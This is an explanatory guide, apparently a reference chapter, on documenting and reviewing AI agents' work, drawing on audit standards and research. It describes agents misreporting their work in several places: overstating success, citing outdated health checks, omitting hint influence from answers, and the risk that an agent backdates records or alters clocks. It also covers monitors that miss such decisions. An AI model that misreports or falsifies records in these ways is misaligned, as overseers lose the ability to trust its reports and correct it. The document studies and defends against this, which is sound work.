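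The account of a failure should come from the raw logs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes agents that reported success despite clear failures, partly because they relied on their own earlier reports instead of examining the logs. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes that a separate curator agent write the account. The curator sees the finished attempt's files but not the failed agent's own story of a near miss. Before its next experiment, the research agent must adopt or reject each of the curator's records and justify the choice.

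Liu and colleagues' format for recording failed attempts stores the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. On five open-ended research tasks, these records sped up later agents' progress, but they could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond what earlier runs had tried. An entry should therefore give the conditions of the failure. For example, "Rounding each item failed with the 2024 version of the tax library" is better than "rounding each item doesn't work" because it leaves a later agent free to try again with a newer version.

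### What can serve as the record of a decision

ISA 230 requires auditors to document their significant judgments, so a file on agent work needs a record of why the agent made its choices. That record could be the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act, an explanation the agent writes afterwards, or a short decision note it must write at set points in the job.

Reasoning text often mentions influences that the answer omits. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. For the 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the hint.

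| Where the hint words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of responses with hint words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. Models were fairly open about following a professor but much less open about hints that involved unauthorised information, where 62.7% of responses had hint words only in the reasoning. Word matching is a crude measure, since a model can mention a professor without admitting the professor's influence, or admit it in other words. Still, a reviewer who has only the final report will probably miss a good deal that the reasoning text contains.

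A model's reasoning text may not show what produced its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented supporting facts and sometimes wrote reasons from which the answer did not follow.

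Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from such experiments. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. When the model does not need it, the text may continue long after the model has settled on an answer. An agent's written steps for reconciling 18,240 invoices are therefore probably better evidence of how it worked than its stated reasons for preferring one library to another.

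Explanations written afterwards are weaker still. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. She then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. One model referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. When the models saw the answers without any context, it was the least accurate of the six, with 23% correct against 33% for guessing, and the most confident, at 88% on average. Three texts on one topic cannot support a general rate, but the result is a good reason not to treat a fluent admission of error as a sign of sound judgment. In audits, the PCAOB expects later explanations to be consistent with the documented evidence, and an agent's should meet at least that standard.

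Requiring a decision note makes it easier to check what an agent decided. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and write an explicit decision line before each move. The move contradicted that line 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. However, DeepSeek-Reasoner produced a readable line in only 62% of its responses. When Wang instead used a program to infer the decision from free text, the apparent contradictions rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, mostly because the program misread sentences that mentioned several possible moves.

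The link between reasons and decisions was much looser. Wang asked Haiku to write its estimated chance of winning, the break-even chance, its rule and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 42%, against a break-even chance of 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the estimate was more than five percentage points above break-even, but it only matched the bet because the hand had "marginal strength". Wang could analyse 653 decisions that differed from the reference strategy, and 33.4% of them broke the model's own stated rule in this way. Nearly all of these were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9% of the total to 6.8%.

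Haiku is a small model from 2025, and poker moves are simpler than most choices in a four-hour job. But Wang could find the errors only because the model had written its inputs, rule and decision on separate lines. A decision note lets a reader see a bad inference, even if it doesn't show the cause.

People also give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their decisions, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out, citing Nisbett and Wilson's psychological research. An auditor's memo on a difficult judgment may not describe what drove it, but a reviewer can still check whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. Similarly, an agent's note that all 37 invoices were for partly returned orders is true or false whatever led the agent to write it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) treats an agent's explanations for refusing to use certain customer records in a similar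 way, as evidence of behaviour, and bases its findings on the logged actions.

The decision note should be the main record, and the reasoning text should stay in the trace. A reviewer who suspects that the agent had a reason it did not report, such as making a test pass, can look for it in the reasoning text.

Programmers already have a format for such notes, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard introduced in 2011. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version with the context, the decision, the alternatives considered and the consequences. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) finds that the format lacks, among other things, a place to record who or what rule made the decision and what the decision does not establish. Both matter for agents, since a reader needs to know whether a person made the choice. The note below fills these gaps for the shop's 37 invoices.

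| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the trace | 11:22, entry 2,205 |
| Matter to settle | Whether to correct 37 invoices that differ by a cent |
| Alternatives | Change the refund program; ask Priya Shah; leave the program alone and report the difference |
| Decision | Leave the refund program alone and report the difference |
| Reason and evidence | All 37 are for partly returned orders, which the older program handles; the request covered only the checkout |
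| Who settled it | The agent, without asking anyone |
| What remains open | Whether refunds should follow the new rounding rule |

The agent should write a note when it chooses between reasonable readings of an instruction, changes its plan, excludes data, alters a test, sets aside a contrary result or departs from its instructions. It should write the note before acting, because afterwards it will know how the choice turned out. The surrounding software can enforce some of this, for example by blocking edits to a test file until a note exists. Separate notes tend to go out of date as a program changes, so *Lore* (2026) puts them in the commit, the saved record of a code change.

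### Closing the file

Paragraph .15 of AS 1215 requires the audit team to finish its procedures, obtain enough evidence and complete its reviews of the working papers before the auditor releases the report. After the release, the team has at most 14 days to assemble the final file.

The PCAOB expected that shortening the period from 45 days to 14 would reduce omissions, leave less opportunity to alter papers improperly and allow earlier inspections, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024). Two investor groups wanted a limit of two days, which the board thought too short to allow for problems such as computer failures. The 14-day limit applies to the largest firms for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to other firms a year later.

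Under paragraph .16, the auditor may not delete anything after the file closes but may add papers. Each addition must show the date it was added, who prepared it and why it was added.

One accountant's case shows what these rules are meant to prevent. In December 2019, PCAOB inspectors told Heber Maughan, a partner at the audit firm MaughanSullivan, that they would inspect the firm. According to the PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2025), he knew which audit they would almost certainly choose. In late January 2020 he created three working papers for it, more than eight months after the file should have closed. Two were checklists with a line confirming that the work was adequately documented. Beside those lines he entered dates in February and March 2019, before either checklist existed.

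Before and during a second inspection, in 2023, Maughan altered more papers and converted them to PDF. He also made indexes showing that a second reviewer had signed off papers between March and August 2022, though he had created some of those papers in or after December 2022. The PCAOB found that he had altered and backdated papers for eight audits. He settled without admitting or denying the findings. The board barred him from working with the firms it oversees and fined him $10,000 instead of $75,000 because of his finances. The breach of paragraph .16 was adding papers after the deadline without disclosing it, whether or not he had done the audit work.

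Maughan's indexes listed reviews of papers that did not yet exist. An agent asked to "complete the file" could rewrite the report, the claim table and every decision note in seconds, with consistent dates and no intent to deceive. If the time of a test run is missing, the agent may fill in a plausible one, as it would in any other form. It should instead leave the field blank and note the gap.

The dates also have to come from a system that the agent can't change. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions firm for deceiving inspection staff*, employees of another audit firm changed their computers' clocks to hide late alterations. An agent that controls its own machine could do the same.

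For the shop, putting the new tax code into use corresponds to releasing the audit report, because people then start to rely on the work. Tom Reid should finish his review before then, even though the agent delivered its report a day earlier. The agent doesn't need 14 days to assemble its papers. As soon as it finishes, the software can store the report and notes with the trace, out of the agent's reach. Reid's review then becomes the first dated addition.

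In January, the PCAOB (2026) sanctioned an audit manager who had taken a previous auditor's working papers, replaced the firm's name, updated the year and added sign-offs. An agent that starts from last month's report can do much the same by accident, so every statement it carries over needs evidence from the current job.

Suppose a customer complains on 3 December about a refund that is a cent short, and Reid asks the agent to correct its report. The agent should write a new version that gives the date, its own model version, Reid's name and the reason for the change, and link to the old version at the top. If it reruns the tests that day, it should record the results in the new version under that date. They can show that the program works now, but not that the agent tested it on 17 November.

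## A report rewritten to meet the test

This example is invented, and the company, its staff and every figure are fictional. Ruth Adeyemi, the finance manager of a furniture group, asks an agent to find any supplier payments that the group made twice between July and September 2026. After 47 minutes the agent delivers this report:

> I checked all payments and found 29 duplicates worth £84,300. Everything else is clean.

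Adeyemi would probably be pleased. She would ask the suppliers for £84,300 and treat the quarter as finished.

The agent searched an export containing 12,400 of the 12,710 payments the group made that quarter, or 97.6%. The other 310 were in a separate system belonging to a subsidiary, Calder Fittings. The agent's rule flagged 37 pairs of payments made to the same supplier, for the same amount, within 30 days of each other. The agent then compared the scanned invoices and found that 29 pairs were duplicates and five were repeat orders. It couldn't decide about the remaining three because each lacked an invoice image. The rule also can't catch a duplicate if someone changed the amount the second time.

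### Where the short report fails

The experienced reviewer for this job knows how companies pay suppliers but has never worked for this group. The table applies each element of the experienced-auditor test to the two sentences Adeyemi received.

| Element | What the short report gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the procedures | "Checked", with no rule | Fails |
| Timing | No date for the search and no dates for the payments | Fails |
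| Extent | "All payments", which is wrong | Fails |
| Results | 29 duplicates and £84,300, without the other eight flagged pairs | Passes in part |
| Evidence obtained | None | Fails |
| Conclusions reached | 29 duplicates and nothing else wrong | Passes |
| Who did the work, and when | Nothing | Fails |
| Who reviewed it, and when | Nothing | Fails |

The report fully meets only one element of the test, which is that the reader can understand the conclusion. "Everything else is clean" is easy to understand, but it has less evidence behind it than any other claim in the report.

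To judge the 29 duplicates, a reviewer needs the exact rule the agent used to match payments. The Arizona Auditor General (2023) describes the basic method as an exact-match search on fields such as invoice number, invoice date, purchase order and amount. Payments that match on more fields are more likely to be duplicates, but requiring more fields to match also misses some duplicates. In 11 of the 29 pairs, staff had typed the invoice number differently the second time, such as INV-2045 and then INV2045. If the agent had required matching invoice numbers, it would have excluded the five repeat orders but missed those 11 duplicates.

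The export lacked 310 payments, or 2.4% of the total. Under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors can't project results from items they selected for a shared characteristic. An agent following that rule wouldn't apply the rate it found, 29 duplicates in 12,400 payments, to estimate that the missing 310 contain 0.7 of a duplicate. The shared characteristic here is the system that recorded the payments, and Calder's staff and controls may be better or worse than the parent company's.

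Separate systems are also a likely source of duplicate payments. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Paying vendors twice is a problem* warns that different departments may each enter the same invoice, and may bypass the software's controls by typing its number inconsistently. If Calder and its parent both paid one invoice, the export would contain only one of the payments, so no search of it could find the pair. AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether the data a company gives them is complete and accurate, or to test the controls that make it so. The agent could have started by comparing the number of rows in the export with the group's monthly payment summaries.

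The short report also omits what happened to the other eight flagged pairs. A forensic analytics textbook from O'Reilly points out that some duplication is always normal, so someone has to review the matches to find the errors and frauds. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Tips to Prevent Duplicate Payments* tells state departments to confirm that identical amounts to one payee are not duplicates. Under *AS 2301*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' responses to risk, the investigation should also establish whether the flagged items reveal a weakness in the company's controls. The 11 retyped invoice numbers do, because they suggest that the group's payment software doesn't recognise an invoice entered in a slightly different form.

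The agent cleared the five repeat orders by finding two different invoices and two delivery notes for each pair of orders. This is much better evidence than confirmation from the purchasing team, since audit standards don't accept staff's answers alone as sufficient. The PCAOB lets auditors investigate flagged items as a group when they share a cause, such as exchange-rate differences, but the agent had to settle these pairs one at a time because each depended on its own invoices.

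"Everything else is clean" also covers 12,326 payments in the export that the rule did not flag. Auditors asked the PCAOB whether a computer search of a whole population is enough evidence when it flags nothing. In *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the board declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but said auditors must still document the purpose, evidence and conclusions. The FRC says AI tools may cover every item in a population but provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing. Here, the search established only that no two of the unflagged payments matched on all three conditions.

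Auditors make some of the same mistakes. The PCAOB says its oversight work has found audits that did not adequately evaluate the reliability of data supplied by companies or the items that computer analysis had flagged.

### The rewritten report

The new version opens with a summary of about 150 words for Adeyemi.

> I compared 12,400 of the group's 12,710 supplier payments for July to September 2026 and found that the company had paid 29 invoices twice, a total of £84,300 in extra payments. I did not check whether suppliers have refunded any of this. Three more pairs of payments may be duplicates, which would add £5,700, but an invoice image is missing from each pair, so I could not tell. I did not check the other 310 payments, which are in Calder Fittings' separate system. I looked for payments to the same supplier, for the same amount, within 30 days, so I may have missed duplicates where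 someone changed the amount, the two payments were further apart, or the first was in June. Could you decide whether I should have access to Calder's payments, and ask the three suppliers for copies of the missing invoices?

Below the summary, the report includes the date and times of the work (6 October, 09:15 to 10:02), the versions of the model and agent software, and the words "Not yet reviewed".

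Copies from the suppliers, like other outside evidence, would generally be more reliable than the company's own records. Adeyemi should still read them with some care, because a supplier that was paid twice may prefer to overlook it.

The table of claims comes next. The pair list it cites is a spreadsheet with one row for each of the 37 flagged pairs.

| Claim | Evidence in the file | Status |
|---|---|---|
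| The export held 12,400 of 12,710 payments | Row count of the export; monthly payment summaries covering both systems | Supported |
| 37 pairs matched the rule | Search script and its output, 09:31 | Supported |
| The company paid 29 invoices twice | Pair list, rows 1–29; in each row, the scans attached to the two payments show one invoice | Supported |
| The extra payments total £84,300 | Sum of the second payments in rows 1–29 | Supported |
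| Staff typed the invoice number differently in 11 of the 29 | Rows 1–11, with both entries | Supported |
| Five pairs are genuine repeat orders | Rows 30–34, with two invoices and two delivery notes for each | Supported |
| Three more pairs are duplicates | Rows 35–37, with one scan missing from each | Insufficient material |
| The other 12,326 payments in the export include no duplicates | The search flagged none of them | Partial: the rule misses changed amounts, longer gaps and payments that repeat one from June |
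| Calder's 310 payments include no duplicates | None | Not tested |

A reviewer who wants to go further can open the file, which holds:

- Adeyemi's request in her own words
- the agent's settings and permissions, which show that it could read payments but not make or change them
- the export as the agent received it, and the three monthly payment summaries
- the search script and its output
- the pair list, with both payment numbers, the dates, the amount, the agent's decision on each pair and the reason for it
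- the 71 invoice scans that exist for the 37 pairs, and ten delivery notes
- a decision note on the 30-day limit, which the agent chose without asking anyone
- the trace.

The short decision note could matter a good deal. If the group usually pays suppliers after 60 days, a second copy of an invoice might easily arrive and be processed more than a month after the first. A reviewer who knows this would want a wider search.

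### What changes in the conclusion

Both versions report the same 29 duplicates and £84,300, and the rewrite mostly adds support for these figures. It also removes an ambiguity, because "worth £84,300" could mean the extra payments alone or both payments in each pair, in which case the extra payments would total only £42,150. The rewrite also presents £84,300 as a minimum, since the total for the pairs the agent flagged would rise to £90,000 if all three undecided pairs turned out to be duplicates.

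"All payments" disappears, because it was false.

The largest change is that the rewritten report also drops "Everything else is clean". Apart from the 58 payments in the 29 duplicate pairs, "everything else" means 12,652 payments. The agent had invoices and delivery notes to clear ten of them, from the five repeat orders. Another six belonged to the undecided pairs, 12,326 had passed a search with known gaps, and 310 were in a system the agent never opened. Only the ten cleared payments can be called clean, so the rewritten report gives each group its own finding.

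The short report gives Adeyemi one task, recovering the money. The rewritten report shows that she also has to arrange access to Calder's payments, obtain three invoices and check for refunds before she writes to 29 suppliers, some of whom may already have paid her back.

Writing down the gaps can also lead to better work. The FRC's text of ISA 230 suggests that preparing a summary of significant matters may help auditors notice an objective they can't achieve. An agent that has written that its rule would miss changed amounts could then search again for the same supplier and invoice number, ignoring amounts, spaces and hyphens. The PCAOB gives a purchasing example of a more thorough method, in which the auditor matches approved orders, invoices and payments for every item. Either method would help Adeyemi more than a well-worded warning, provided the agent then reported what the new search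 could and couldn't find.

The summary mentions only gaps that could plausibly hide a duplicate and that Adeyemi or the agent could do something about. It doesn't warn that the bank might have recorded a payment wrongly.

### A checklist for other tasks

The same questions apply to a program repair or a literature review. The person delegating the work can put them in the agent's instructions and use them again to check the report. The agent shouldn't return them as a completed checklist. Under ISA 230, a separate checklist is unnecessary where the documents in the file already demonstrate compliance, and each item an agent ticked would be another claim to verify.

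1. Does the summary answer the original request, and mention any part of it that the agent did not do?
2. How many items did the agent examine, out of how many, and where does the total come from?
3. Why are any items missing, and could they differ from the rest?
4. Is the rule, query or test exact enough for someone else to run it again?
5. What would that method miss, and could a second method find it cheaply?
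6. Does everything the method flagged have an outcome, and do the outcomes add up to the number flagged?
7. Does the report distinguish "found nothing", "could not tell" and "did not look"?
8. Does each figure have a unit, a period and a clear description of what it includes?
9. Can the reader go straight from each important claim to the record behind it?
10. Does the report include results that point away from the conclusion, and what the agent did about them?
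11. Which choices did the agent make without asking, and would a different choice have changed the answer?
12. Did the last check run after the last change to the work?
13. Does the report identify the model version, the time of the work and the person who reviewed it, or state that nobody has?
14. Do words such as "all", "none", "clean" and "verified" cover anything that the evidence does not?

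## Testing whether a report passes and whether it is true

An agent can follow a good checklist and still deliver a report that outsiders can't use, or one that is clear but false. The person who delegated the work may miss either fault, because they can fill gaps in the report from memory and usually haven't read the trace. A short procedure can catch both.

### Handing the file to an outsider

1. Before looking at the report, someone who can read the trace lists the eight or ten facts that matter most to the conclusion.
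2. An experienced reviewer who took no part in the work receives the file. They can't question the agent or the person who delegated the job.
3. Working only from the file, the reviewer writes down what the agent did, who approved or checked it and when, what evidence supports each conclusion, and what they doubt. They also note every question they would have liked to ask.
4. The person who wrote the list compares the reviewer's account with it and with the trace.
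5. One of them then takes the most important claims and checks each against its records.

The reviewer must write the account before opening the trace.

For the online shop's tax change, the list might include the rounding rule, Priya Shah's approval, the 24 skipped tests and the 37 invoices that differed by a cent. If the reviewer, a programmer from another company, writes that the new totals matched all 18,240 past invoices, the file either omits the 37 exceptions or puts them where a careful reader could miss them. If the reviewer asks what happens when a customer returns part of an order, the file doesn't explain the older refund program. A single reviewer may have read carelessly, so an important file should have two reviewers.

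*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, includes a small review of this kind. Two of the researchers received a packet with ten conversations, the tool calls and results, and the policy the agent had to follow. They worked separately, using only the packet, until both had finished. For each conversation they answered six questions, such as whether the agent's statements about its actions matched the tool results, and whether the user had agreed to a change after the agent described it. They had to answer "Unsure" whenever the record did not settle a question. The two agreed on all 60 answers. Ten cases are few, and the reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, but the narrow questions and the "Unsure" option are worth copying.

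A model can carry out part of the third step. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) gave a model only an agent's final report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. They compared its answers with the logs of 5,289 real coding sessions. The average score was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. They also found that the reports referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions.

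Those figures are less bad than they sound, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, but an experienced reviewer needs to know about the test run that counted, not every file the agent opened before it. The list in the first step should therefore contain significant facts rather than a sample of actions.

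Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did. The comparison in the fourth step should therefore cover anything that appears in both the plan and the report but not in the trace.

### Unclear files and false files

The remedy depends on which check the file fails.

| | The records support the claims | The records contradict the claims or fall short of them |
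|---|---|---|
| An outsider can follow the file | Rely on the report, and judge the quality of the work separately | Correct the report, and find out whether the work is unfinished |
| An outsider can't follow the file | Add the missing facts from the trace | Rewrite the report from the records before deciding anything |

The report "Implemented option B as agreed" may be true and still fail the standard. To fix it, the agent only has to explain what option B was, who agreed to it and when.

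A clear but false report is more dangerous because the reader has no reason to stop and check it. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent submitted a fix and then reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but its result showed an older version of the program. Later checks found the old version still running and the new one not yet started. An outsider could easily have summarised this report, but would have found the error only by checking which version the health check showed.

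Some crude mismatches take seconds to find. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 1.7% of the agents' pull requests (proposals to merge code changes) it examined had descriptions that were highly inconsistent with the code, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge. It advises reviewers to confirm that the change isn't empty, ask whether the description is too brief for the amount of code, and look for leftover template text such as "I'm starting to work on it". The "deployed and healthy" report could pass all of these checks.

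The slower check, against records, should start with reports that claim the job is finished. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without having run its final version.

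### What coding agents misreport

Claims of success also dominate the errors Yang and colleagues classified. The errors come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions by developers who chose to share their logs. The researchers began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate reports by agents. They kept only those in which a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims, and the records showed what had gone wrong in 339 of them. Two researchers independently sorted the 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

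| Category | Subtype | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 3.2% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were ten |
| | Wrong account of an action | 3.8% | It listed a button among those that had received a pop-up hint, but had only imported the code for it |
| | Wrong check result | 6.2% | It reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that didn't rule out errors |
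| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 0.9% | It traced a piece of web page code to the wrong component |
| | Wrong object | 3.8% | It edited a list on the settings page and credited the change to a different part of the program |
| | Wrong version | 3.5% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of an older version |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Incomplete work | 32.4% | It reported that all changes were in place when some controls on the page still lacked the new menu |
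| | Unhandled conditions | 20.9% | It raised a search limit to 20,000 and promised full results, but the screen still asked for 100 |
| | Intermediate result as proof | 16.5% | It tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Unproven cause | 7.4% | It blamed one audio component for the silence without isolating it |
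| | Wrong technical rule | 5.0% | It stated that a tool prints no completion message in trial runs, and the user produced a trial run with the message |

Many overstated claims accompany real work. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the project's main repository, while the pull request the user cared about drew on a contributor's separate copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. Checking the tests would not have revealed the mistake, because they had passed.

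Such claims are usually easy to correct without discarding what the agent achieved. In the plugin case, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in and that startup in the real program remained untested.

The researchers also found that, after a user objected, handling the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The times include waiting, so they don't measure human labour. About 40% of the users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions, though the failing software may account for some of the dissatisfaction.

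The category shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. To estimate how common errors are, the team randomly sampled 500 other sessions and was able to take one report from each of 435. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The team did not count a claim as unfaithful if the records could not settle it, so the true share may be higher. The sessions come from public projects and early adopters of one logging tool, so results may differ for companies' private projects.

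### How far an automatic check can go

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, to check reports automatically. It receives a report and the part of the trace that precedes it, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records and returns a judgment with its evidence. The four categories guide what it looks for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

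The researchers tested FaithDetector and the baseline on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had labelled themselves. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful (its precision), and it caught 86.98% of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). The baseline had 78.75% precision and 59.71% recall.

A reader also needs to know how common unfaithful claims were. By this reference's own arithmetic from the published figures, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful (100 in 487, or 20.5%). For every 100 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector correctly flags about 87 and, at 90.93% precision, wrongly flags about 8.7 faithful ones. Yang and colleagues report that it leaves 97.76% of faithful claims unflagged, so those 8.7 are 2.24% of the faithful claims, which makes about 387 faithful claims for every 100 unfaithful ones. The whole numbers below reproduce the published percentages.

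| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Claims passed without an alarm | 1,893 | 1,989 |
| Unfaithful share of the passed claims | 3.3% | 9.8% |

A 3.3% error rate per claim can mean a much higher rate per report, because the reports in the test averaged nearly six claims. If FaithDetector passes all six claims in a report and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 1 − (1 − 0.0333)⁶, or about 18%. For the baseline it is about 46%.

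Independence is doubtful because unfaithful claims cluster. Reports with one or two account for at most 62 + 2 × 43 = 148 of the 484, so at least 336 must come from the 57 worst reports, an average of nearly six each. An agent that misunderstands one thing will probably repeat the mistake in several claims. If the claims FaithDetector misses cluster in the same way, most reports that it passes are cleaner than you would expect from the 18%, and a few contain several errors. The 63 missed claims came from at most 63 of the 409 reports, or 15%.

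Spot checks are more useful when false claims cluster in the same reports. A reviewer who opens the evidence for five of a report's 20 claims at random has a 25% chance of finding the false claim if there is only one, but a 60% chance of finding at least one if there are three. Once one claim turns out to be false, the reviewer should check the rest.

The 3.3% also depends on how often the agent misreports. If half its claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 12% of the passed claims would be unfaithful. If only 5% of the agent's claims were unfaithful, the figure would be 0.7%.

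FaithDetector's scores depend on the accuracy of the labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors. Some of its false alarms occur because it applies a stricter standard of evidence than the researchers did. In one report, an agent stated that installing a program's components had created a certain file. The file had been absent beforehand, the installation succeeded, and the installation normally creates that file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

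Other automatic checkers have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the researchers for 36%. Both studies used SWE-chat, but with different models, claims and instructions, so the checkers can't be ranked. Anyone who adopts an automatic checker should first test it on a few dozen claims that a person has already judged.

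### Choices the report never mentions

FaithDetector checks what an agent claimed, so it can pass a report that is true but omits an important choice. The shop's agent could have written such a report by leaving out its decision to set aside the 37 invoices. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models acting as monitors can find choices that a user ought to verify, and point to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

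- **SpecGAP.** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing a set of programs. The monitor must find rules that the code follows but the document no longer gives.
- **SilentSwap.** They made five changes to each program that contradict its document but leave its existing tests passing, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match.
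- **FeedbackTrace.** They cut off 100 real SWE-chat sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor must identify the decision without seeing the objection.

Eight models worked first from the original material and then from a version organised by the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), a program that makes no model calls. EBG groups each demand in a trace with the actions and responses that followed it, and keeps references to the original entries.

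The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of the FeedbackTrace sessions with the original traces and in 37–61% with EBG, and every model improved. On SilentSwap, the score for locating the changed code rose from 0.26–0.56 to 0.41–0.71, where 1 is perfect. Models that found the evidence did not always understand it better, and GPT-5.6 Terra described the users' concerns slightly less accurately with EBG than without it.

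Without EBG, the average of three models on FeedbackTrace fell from 0.67 for the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 for the longest third. EBG recovered about 0.11 of that loss.

Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without.

| Monitor | Alarms when warranted: original trace | With EBG | Alarms when not warranted: original trace | With EBG |
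|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Luna raised an alarm almost every time, so its alarms carried little information. GLM-5.3 with EBG was much more selective but missed nearly half of the decisions that mattered. All eight models ran with reasoning off or low, so they might do better at higher reasoning settings.

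The team also connected EBG to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks, each once with EBG and once without. Codex disclosed all five planned problems with EBG and none without it. In one task, a program's connection checks passed only because it reused saved responses and never contacted the live service. Five single runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that prompting an agent to review its own evidence before it reports can lead it to disclose problems it would otherwise omit. Even with EBG, the monitors often missed decisions in the traces, which is a good reason to have the agent write a note when it makes each decision.

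### How well people catch errors

Sun and colleagues did not test human reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that browses the web, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed.

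The second study compared ways of presenting an agent's finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer linked to its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they could see evidence for each criterion.

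In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the ordinary trace, with links between them. Participants judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgments out of 48. By this reference's calculation from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the difference came from accepting two more right answers with the new one. They also found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

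*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a workflow diagram built from the trace. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors, and the diagram improved their understanding and error detection over a prompt-only condition. But they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence, so the diagram probably helped most by showing them where to look.

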